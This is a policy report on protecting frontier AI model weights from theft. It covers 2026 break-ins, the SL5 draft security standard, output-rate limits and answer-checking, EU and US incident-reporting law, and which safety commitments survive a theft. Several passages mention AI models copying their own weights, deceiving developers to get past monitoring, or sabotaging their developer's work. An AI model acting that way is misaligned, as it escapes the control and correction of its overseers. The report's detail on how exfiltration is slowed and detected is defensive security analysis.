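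Outsiders also broke into OpenAI in July 2026, as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies them as researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, who used Anthropic's Claude. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that they took control of two employee accounts. Tom's Hardware, which Harjas cites, reported that they reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change to it as proof.

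Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets and that the US should not let them advance AI further until they can resist such an attack. The Hacktron case supports part of this. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand ten experienced professionals working for several months, but three people with a commercial AI model got into employee accounts at a company rated at about that level. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Hacktron reached any weights, however. At Anthropic, someone with an employee's account would still need a colleague's approval and would face limits on how fast data can leave. OpenAI says it has similar controls.

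The code also matters, though, because it may contain many of the techniques that RAND calls algorithmic insights. An intruder who stole only the code could still shorten the developer's lead.

### What the absence of known thefts shows

The 2026 incidents became known because someone outside the company had a reason to disclose them. Hacktron's researchers were looking for flaws to report. Anthropic learned about its contractors from an outside tip. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible. An intelligence service that copied a model would have no reason to disclose the theft, and the developer might never notice it.

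How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If d is that likelihood, then:

P(theft has happened, given that none is public) = P(theft) × (1 − d) ÷ [1 − P(theft) × d]

Suppose that, before considering the public record, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a leading model has been stolen. If 80% of such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate to about 8%. If only 10% would have become public, the estimate falls only to about 28%. The 30% is arbitrary, but the contrast would be similar with other starting points.

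The higher value of d fits thieves who publish or sell what they take. LLaMA's leak became public almost immediately, and a criminal gang demanding a ransom or offering a model for sale would be hard to overlook. The experts RAND interviewed said that states' most sophisticated operations rarely become public, so the lower value fits states. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has published a leading closed model, but weak evidence about whether governments have stolen one.

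The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is some further evidence that they did not have Fable's weights. In 2026 they were still distilling Claude on a huge scale, and Zhipu tried and failed to copy Fable's hacking abilities this way, which a company with the weights would not have needed to do. However, a government could have stolen the weights and kept them for its own use, particularly if sharing them might reveal the theft.

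### A draft standard for SL5

Gekker and colleagues call securing weights against top-tier adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security". The most detailed public attempt to say what it would take is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. It lists 43 controls for protecting a model against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, includes about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, governments and data centre operators. Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

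The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to a US government catalogue of security controls, most of which a developer would also need. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends building on a proven set of controls until a standard specifically for AI exists.

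| Area | Examples of requirements | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Windowless, shielded rooms; interlocking entry doors; no wireless devices | Can a company credibly certify its own building? |
| Networks | No connection to any outside network; weights in separate enclaves, each inside one facility | Can encrypted links between distant sites withstand states? |
| Chips | Memory that the host computer cannot read; encrypted links between chips; resistance to tampering | Will suitable chips be available in time? |
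| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two people for critical operations on weights | Can private vetting work without government help? |
| Supplies and data | Inspection of components; screening of all outside data for hidden attacks | Can anyone reliably detect such data? |

The rules for buildings are based on those US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. Shielding and filtered power lines must contain electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal what a computer is processing. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. FAI notes that current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection of this kind outside classified facilities. Shielding is difficult to add to a finished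 building, so what a developer builds now limits the security it can have in 2028.

**Chips.** In an ordinary server, a host processor manages the AI chips and may be able to read their memory, so an intruder who controls the host may reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to control access to its own memory and run only approved code. They judge that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host processor for this protection, and that commercial security claims do not cover physical attacks. A developer can't fix this after delivery, so it has to persuade the chip company to include the features during design, years before the chip goes on sale.

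**Staff.** Everyone would fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access. People in the middle tier would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The next tier would also have to give notice of travel, and the top tier, who are trusted with the weights, would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

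These rules would cover the insiders whom Anthropic's standard leaves out, but a company has less power to investigate its staff than a government. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can meet the threat. They also list unresolved problems with monitoring employees under California and Illinois privacy laws, and with vetting people who are not US citizens. Requiring two people for each critical operation helps when vetting fails, because a spy service then has to recruit both.

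### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past every other control still has to move a very large file. The draft standard uses this by placing a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which holds even if nobody detects the theft. At a limit of one megabit per second, the time needed to send out a two-terabyte model is:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

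That is long enough for a developer to notice the traffic, or for a better model to replace the one being copied. Monitoring alone is less dependable. FAI warns that methods used in ordinary office networks may not be feasible at the speeds AI systems need, and that companies may hesitate to stop a suspicious job because they would lose computing time.

The limit also restricts the developer's own work. Assuming four bytes per token, one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 600 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. That is very few for a company trying to automate its research. A limit ten times as high would allow 6,000 agents but would let an attacker steal the weights in less than three weeks.

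Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use the available capacity better. For example, the system could remove a model's reasoning before sending out an answer, or combine many results into one. A powerful model inside the enclave could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside to carry it out. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, removing it would let ten times as many agents work within the same limit, but anyone monitoring them from outside the enclave could no longer see that reasoning.

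The method depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. Compression weakens this protection because a smaller copy takes less time to send. The draft gives no specific limit and leaves each developer to set one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so developers also need the rules on rooms and staff.

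### Checking a model's answers

A developer can make the limit more effective by checking what passes through it. An intruder who controls the server that runs a model may disguise other data as ordinary answers. To detect this, a second, trusted computer can repeat a sample of the requests and compare its answers with the ones that were sent. Genuine answers may not match exactly, because chips can produce slightly different results when they perform the same calculations in a different order. The check therefore has to allow for the normal amount of variation, and an intruder can hide data only within that variation.

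Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of check in a 2025 paper on verifying language models' answers, using openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, the check reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so getting the same amount of data out would take more than 200 times as long. It wrongly flagged about 0.01% of genuine output.

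In the example above, a 200-fold slowdown would turn 185 days into about 100 years. A developer could also use the improvement to raise the limit to 100 megabits per second, enough for about 60,000 agents. The two-terabyte file would then take less than two days to send openly but about a year to send covertly past the check. The higher limit would remove much of the conflict between security and research speed.

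These figures assume that answers are the only data leaving the enclave and that the intruder has not also compromised the checker. The leading models are far larger than those in the experiment, and a developer would have to confirm that the larger models' answers vary as little. A service with millions of users sends out so much text that weights hidden in even a small fraction of it could add up to a whole model.

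### The cost to research and sales

Under SL5, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. This rule would apply to any work that directly uses the weights, including interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to understand its behaviour. Strict security could therefore slow safety research as well as research on making models more capable.

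Training across several sites might become impossible. Each enclave has to stay within one facility and cannot connect to other enclaves over a network, so large transfers between them would have to be made on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange their training updates this way once a day. A developer with chips in several regions would then have to train more slowly or concentrate its chips in one place.

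The draft allows faster work outside the enclaves but still on the isolated network, where AI models could write and run experiments on confined machines without a person first reviewing all the code. Thiergart and colleagues chose this arrangement because their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

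A company that relies on sales would find the change harder. The isolated network has no public services, so a developer could not protect a model at SL5 and also offer it to customers over the internet. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, Anthropic could protect Mythos at SL5 only if it withdrew Fable or built it from different weights.

### Who would build it, and by when

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not make this investment alone, for two reasons. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The second reason resembles Google's argument about collective action, but the first would apply even to a company with no rivals.

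Nevo wants the US government to lead a programme lasting two to three years. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Full-scale data centres would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. Other parts of the programme would develop tamper-resistant chips, trace suppliers and help companies vet staff, for which Nevo sees a precedent in the nuclear industry.

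The government would also test the companies' systems every three months by attacking them with insiders' credentials, physical break-ins and previously unknown software flaws. These tests would address Anthropic's objection to the December reviews, because they would measure the defences from inside. The government's testers would also learn a great deal about how to break into private companies, and that knowledge would need protection.

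Nevo, like the SL5 Task Force, wants the government and companies to develop the means to protect a model at SL5 but use them only if the model's abilities make this necessary. Nevo argues that preparing this option does not in itself slow AI development. That is largely true of research into chips and software, and it makes the proposal easier for companies to accept. But the option is useful only if a developer uses it early enough. If a developer waits until a model can automate AI research and then needs six months to switch to SL5, the model remains exposed until then. At a 2% chance of theft per month, the chance that it is stolen before the switch is complete is about 11%.

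Some preparation has begun. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on securing AI data centres and invited comments until 25 September 2026. The final version may become part of government contracts, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

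*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, longer than Nevo's programme. Even the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late for the models it is meant to protect. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

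Nevo intends the pilot facilities partly for this gap. If a developer discovered after training that a model was critical to national security, it could move the model into one as an emergency measure. The developer could not train the model's successor there, however, so it would have to delay that work or do it under weaker protection.

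## What laws require before and after a theft

No legal text on advanced AI in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to reach SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale. The EU's text calls for protection against criminals and insiders, and for a report within five days if someone copies a model's weights. The California and New York laws let developers choose their own level of protection and require them to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

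### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code written by independent experts gives the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to show it some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The duties began in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, began a year later.

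The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says each developer must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Closely following RAND's SL3, the chapter defines the outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include senior managers, researchers, spies hired as staff, and models that copy their own weights.

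This is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Because Anthropic signed the Code, meeting ASL-3 alone does not appear to be enough to comply with it.

The Code neither names nor excludes state attackers. They could count as "other expected threat actors", and developers would struggle to call them unexpected. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) describes weights as high-value targets for "sophisticated state actors". But Anthropic has conceded that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. If regulators required every Security Goal to cover them, every leading developer would be in breach, so a less strict reading seems more likely for now.

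The Code lists measures that a developer must adopt or replace with something equally effective. These include a register of every place that holds the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, background checks and limits on output rate. The developer then explains to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet its goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, uses SL3 as the goal for one level of hacking ability.

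The Code exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal an exempt model, but the exemption applies no matter who published the more capable one. If a thief put the weights of the world's most capable model online for anyone to download, the Code, read literally, would exempt every weaker model from its security duties.

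### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties".

Those words cover both employees and foreign governments, but they set no minimum level of protection. A developer could write that it does not defend against foreign governments and still comply with the law by following its plan. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to the companies' own plans, including their lists of attackers they don't defend against. It also forbids materially misleading statements about those plans, so a dispute like the one over Anthropic's cloud partners could now interest the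 state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Violations of SB 53 are hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This matters especially for weight security, because outsiders can test a public model's filters but cannot inspect its developer's servers.

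Another problem is that SB 53 does not define "unreleased." It could mean weights that nobody has published, which would include those of Claude Fable. It could also mean the weights of models that customers cannot use yet, which would exclude the many copies on servers that handle public requests. The first meaning makes more sense as a security rule, but elsewhere the law uses "release date" for the date a model becomes available.

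New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended it, repeats California's wording on protecting weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law in November and that a separate state office had begun registering developers.

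### When a theft becomes reportable

Both American laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Accessing or copying weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Both laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents. The rule therefore does not cover a theft that could soon kill people but has not yet hurt anyone.

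Self-exfiltration can be reportable before anyone is injured. A separate part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If no one has been injured, a developer might therefore have to report a model that tricked its way past monitoring to copy itself, but not a foreign agent who copied the same files.

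Under the EU Code, theft of model weights is reportable whether or not anyone is injured. The Code's list of reportable breaches includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which it defines as access or transfer by the model or any unauthorised actor. Theft by a state is therefore reportable even if the developer's Security Goal did not cover states.

Anthropic's June proposal also drops the injury condition and counts any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights". A government agency would receive the reports and share them with relevant federal bodies and national laboratories, which are better placed than a state emergency office to respond to a foreign intelligence service. However, the reporting deadline is three times as long as the EU's, and access without copying would not count.

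| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection required | Against criminals, insiders and other expected attackers | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Against outside and insider threats, scaled to the consequences |
| State attackers | Not named; arguably "expected" | Neither included nor excluded | Neither included nor excluded | Named as a threat, with no specific standard |
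| Reportable theft | Any | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Any |
| Normal deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | A designated federal agency |

Anthropic's proposal would also require regular attempts to break into a developer's own systems, including tests of insider threats. It makes no exception for employees with access to the weights, so it would require broader protection than Anthropic promises under ASL-3. Anthropic's reason is that a model "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". Amodei's later legislative outline also includes outside testing.

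### RAND's four ways to enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to find out what makes security rules work. It concludes that a regime needs a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply. The report also describes four options for AI.

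| Model | Who runs it | Checks | Consequences of falling short | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department, under a law passed by Congress | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that runs federal purchasing | Regular scans and outside audits | Loss of authorisation to supply the government | Medium |
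| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Regular scans and outside audits | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common checks | No formal penalty | Low |

Mitch and colleagues give only the first model explicit goals for protection against states. They expect it to cost companies the most, and they warn that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and burden small firms. Companies can leave a voluntary programme if its requirements are too strict. A company that does not sell to the government would lose nothing by ignoring the second model.

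SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine features of the first and last models. Under both laws, the state can fine a developer, but the developer writes the requirements. The EU Code is closer to government-enforced standards, because it sets a minimum range of attackers to defend against and has developers send detailed reports to a regulator. However, it doesn't provide for government penetration tests, and it calls for independent security reviews only "as appropriate".

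Mitch and colleagues suggest that the choice of regulatory approach should depend mainly on how dangerous decision-makers think AI could become. Those who expect catastrophic harm have reason to prefer strict government standards, while a more moderate view may justify voluntary schemes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm, so they have accepted much of the case for the strictest approach.

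California may be moving in that direction. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in November.

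### A theft in March, discovered in June

Suppose someone copies a leading model's weights on 10 March 2027, when all three texts apply, and the developer discovers the theft on 15 June. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough to be covered by both American laws. The table gives the developer's deadlines for a first report. The last column assumes the developer also knows by 15 June that the theft has led to an injury.

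| Text | Nobody hurt | Someone injured |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 20 June | 20 June, or earlier if the incident also seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | No report | 30 June |
| RAISE Act | No report | 18 June |
| Anthropic's proposal | 30 June | 30 June |

No reporting deadline runs during the 97 days before the discovery, because each depends on what the developer knows or has good reason to believe. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore have fewer reports to file than one that watches its systems closely. The EU Code partly corrects for this by requiring tools that detect suspicious activity and a team that responds to alerts. If the developer missed the copying because it lacked these tools or this team, it may already have broken the Code. California and New York would have to find a promise in the developer's own framework that the developer had broken.

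In Europe, the first report has to cover when and how the theft happened, the resulting harm, and what the developer has done or recommends the authorities do. The developer must update it at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 18 July, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident can count as resolved while the thief still has the model, because the Code requires the developer to repair the harm only "if possible".

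The theft would probably also force the developer to reassess its safety framework and its report on the model. If it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, it must review it and update it as needed. It must also update the report if the theft has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Until it can show that they are, the Code does not let it proceed with developing, selling or using the model. One option is to withdraw the model from the market, but this would not affect the stolen copy.

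If nobody has been hurt, neither California's nor New York's law requires the developer to tell the state about the theft or to reassess the model because of it. The developer must still review its framework once a year, send regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. After 15 June, it could not safely repeat a claim that its weights had never left its control, but it could stay silent about the theft.

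An employee might still reveal the theft. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A secret theft of a model that could help people make weapons might qualify.

Suppose that in August a criminal group uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The American reporting duties would depend on the developer connecting the death to its stolen model, which it may never do because it has no logs from the thief's machines. If a government stole the model and used the copy only for espionage or AI research, it might injure nobody, and the developer would then never have to report the theft under this part of either law.

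New York's office could narrow this gap because the New York State Senate's text lets the office consider further reporting requirements that promote safety. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would spread a warning faster, but only after a developer had filed a report.

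None of the texts expressly requires the developer to announce the theft publicly. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. California's office will publish only an annual report of anonymised, combined information, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full law. New York's first such report is due in 2028. In Europe, the developer must publish summaries of its framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators could argue that a theft makes publication necessary, but the developer may remove details to protect its security or commercial secrets.

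The Code also mentions "offering tools for other actors" to reduce risks, but only as an example of a possible safety measure. If the developer had restricted the stolen model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, the developer could file every European report on time and still withhold the model from other hospitals and software companies. Those hospitals and companies would not know that an attacker had been able to search their systems with it since March.

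## Which commitments survive theft, compared across the plans

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety plans of 12 AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 plans contain safeguards against misuse, and 11 contain measures to protect model weights. The exception is the plan from Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR notes that the safeguards work only while the developer securely holds the weights. Two of the smaller companies accept this in their plans. Magic, which builds AI for programmers, describes its refusals and monitoring as "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, defines its safeguards on the assumption that nobody has breached its security.

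Other commitments depend less on weight security or fail in a different way. The result can also depend on whether a state secretly steals the model or the model leaks.

### Six commitments and two kinds of theft

| Commitment | No theft | A state keeps its copy secret | A public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Block most misuse and reveal some of the rest | Have no effect on the state; still work on everyone else | Work only on people who keep using the hosted model |
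| Staged access | Gives defenders a head start | Fails against the state; holds against others | Fails against everyone |
| Pauses | Give time for safety work but use up part of the lead | The state keeps working, and the developer may not know | Any group with enough chips can keep working, and the developer knows |
| Capability testing | Shows which safeguards a model needs | Results describe the copy at first, but the safeguards are gone | The same, though published results help others prepare |
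| Alignment training | Makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's values | Lasts until the state removes it | Lasts in some copies, while others circulate without it |
| Checks against sabotage by the developer's own models | Can catch a model that works against its developer | Still work inside the company; do not cover the copy | Still work inside the company; do not cover the copies |

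After a secret theft, the developer's monitoring records would look normal, because they cover only requests to its own servers. Ordinary criminals would still face the developer's filters. After a leak, those filters would stop only people who lack the skill or the chips to run a copy, and that group would shrink once someone offered the leaked model as an online service.

Staged access fails against the same people. A leak gives the model to attackers and unvetted defenders alike, so the restriction no longer protects anyone and the developer can lift it. If the model is instead stolen secretly and the developer doesn't notice, it has no reason to lift the restriction.

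A secret theft by the strongest rival may be worse for pauses than a leak. A leak shortens the developer's lead over every company with enough chips, but the developer and its government find out about it and can decide whether a pause still makes sense.

Test results remain true of a stolen copy until the thief changes it. The developer's decisions based on those results are less likely to hold after a theft. According to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests when it tests a closed model's safeguards. If it plans to publish the weights, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Someone who steals a closed model can also train it further, but Meta may never have tested the safeguards against that.

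A state that stole the model would probably remove its refusals but keep the alignment training that makes it follow instructions. A theft can also make the safeguards on the developer's hosted model easier to defeat, because someone with a private copy can search for prompts that get around its training, without risking a ban, and then try them on the hosted model. The filters offer some protection against these prompts because they are separate programs that the thief may not have.

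Theft weakens checks against sabotage by a developer's own models less than it weakens the other commitments. A developer can keep reviewing the code its models write and monitoring their work, and it is about as likely as before to catch a model working against it. These checks do not help anyone who runs the stolen copy, so a state that trusts it with important work would have to discover any harmful tendencies for itself.

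### What four other developers promise

Under the current version of its framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta considers theft when it rates a model's risk. In chemistry and biology, a model can reach the highest level, Critical, if it could contribute to a catastrophe even before release, for example because someone steals the weights. Meta then restricts access to the weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording lets cost limit security at the highest risk level, and Meta does not use it at the level below.

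Meta also argues that the restrictions a Critical model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because many employees have to work with a model to improve it. Strong enough security would therefore mean pausing development. Meta promises to continue only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Microsoft calls security the "first priority" of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Models that Microsoft rates high-risk need protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, this requirement makes no exception for employees with access to the weights. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promises its strongest security but doesn't name the attackers it should stop. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data,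 and acknowledges that the methods for this level of security need more work. Microsoft will pause development and release if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon says it protects the weights and guardrails because an attacker with access could "remove or bypass existing guardrails". In the section on security measures, it describes its encryption, hardware keys and isolated networks in detail but does not specify which attackers they should stop.

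In the plan that METR quoted in December 2025, xAI claimed that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor". In June, xAI (2026) replaced this claim with a promise to maintain a documented Security Goal, a term from the EU Code. The goal will list the attackers that xAI's measures are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. The new promise covers more attackers, but xAI no longer claims that its security can stop any of them, and it gives no security level. Anthropic has conceded that no leading developer can yet stop state attackers, so xAI's goal is probably still an ambition.

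### How many plans name attackers or levels

By a rough count from METR's quotations, six of the 12 companies name a class of outside attacker or use RAND's levels: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Magic, Microsoft and xAI. The 2026 plans of Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not change that number.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' plans on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only two companies scored above zero for setting a measurable threshold for their security. One was Google DeepMind, which received 50% because it refers to RAND's security levels. For stating in words how strong security must be, G42 received 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, and OpenAI 10%.

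Companies that set clear targets did not always describe clear measures. Amazon scored highest for its security measures, at 74%, while Meta scored 10% and xAI zero. An outsider needs both the target and the measures to judge a plan, since a list of controls is hard to assess without knowing which attackers they are meant to stop.

These scores apply to the companies' plans as written by 2025, and they measure what a company promises rather than how secure it is. G42, for example, has a high score, and its plan says that at the second of its four levels even a state-sponsored organisation should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights, which is much easier to promise than to achieve.

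Stelling and colleagues also found that pause commitments were weak even apart from the risk of theft. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less.

### Filters that stop 95% of misuse

The dependence formula can give rough numbers for the first row of the comparison. Suppose a developer's filters stop 95% of misuse of the hosted model and none of the misuse of a stolen copy. Suppose also that, while the model remains dangerous, there is a 20% chance that a particular state steals the weights and keeps them secret, and an independent 5% chance that the weights leak publicly.

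Members of the public get a copy only if there is a leak:

Protection against the public = P(no leak) × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

The state can steal its own copy or download a leaked one:

Protection against the state = P(no state theft) × P(no leak) × 0.95 = 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 72%

Even perfect filters would raise the second figure only to 76%, because the state has a 24% chance of getting a copy by one route or the other. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

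| Change | Against the public | Against the state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Filters stop 99% of misuse | 94% | 75% |
| The chance of a leak falls to 1% | 94% | 75% |
| The chance of state theft falls to 10% | 90% | 81% |
| The chance of state theft rises to 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Filters stop only 40% of misuse | 38% | 30% |
| Filtered training data stops half of the misuse of a stolen copy | 93% | 84% |

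Cutting the chance of a leak from 5% to 1% helps exactly as much as improving the filters from 95% to 99%. Halving the chance that the state steals the weights helps about three times as much as either. Filtering the training data helps even more in this example, because it is the only measure in the table that still works after a theft.

Weight security becomes more important as a developer improves its filters, because a theft then removes more protection. Meta's example of a release standard would require a model to respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a biological weapons test, and to 40% when testers use typical jailbreak methods. These scores don't measure the share of real misuse that filters would stop. But if filters stopped only 40% of misuse, the possibility of theft would reduce protection against the state by about ten percentage points, compared with 23 for filters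 that stop 95%.

The 90% figure is also an average of two very different outcomes. If the model doesn't leak, which is most likely, the filters stop 95% of misuse, but if it does, they stop almost none. Filters that miss 5% of requests may still frustrate a long weapons project, while a leaked model would help at every step.

Theft and leaks are probably not independent, since the same weakness could lead to both. But however they are related, protection against the state stays between 71% and 76%.

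### How quickly free models catch up

One objection to treating weight security as the first assumption is that a theft matters only briefly, because anyone can soon download an equally capable model. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The delay is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3 to be about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This October result casts doubt on the security blog's opinion that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 by August. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking ability.

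Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions.

The objection is right that a theft matters for misuse only for a limited time, but the same limit applies to the safeguards that weight security protects. If a free model will offer the same dangerous help in six months, the filters on the hosted model will also lose most of their value by then. That is a reason to expect less from the whole plan, but the filters still depend on the weights staying secure.

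Six months is also longer than the delay some commitments are meant to provide. A 12-week head start for defenders or a three-month pause would end before free models caught up. A thief may get the model even before its release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months and free models match it six months after release, someone who steals it at the start of internal use could be nine months ahead of everyone who waits for a free one.

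A state that can steal each new model can stay close to the leading developer instead of waiting for free models, which remain months behind. If it uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, it may keep part of the advantage even after others catch up with that model.

### What thieves can do with limited computing power

Thieves also need chips to run a stolen model. Meta may count access to computing power among the barriers to misuse when it assesses a model. How much this barrier helps depends on what the thief wants to do.

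A two-terabyte model needs 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights, plus some spare memory to run. An individual would struggle to buy that equipment, but a criminal group might rent it. Once the model is running, generating 100 million tokens, more than a person could read in a year of full-time work, costs $500 at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate. Even $5,000 would not deter a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon.

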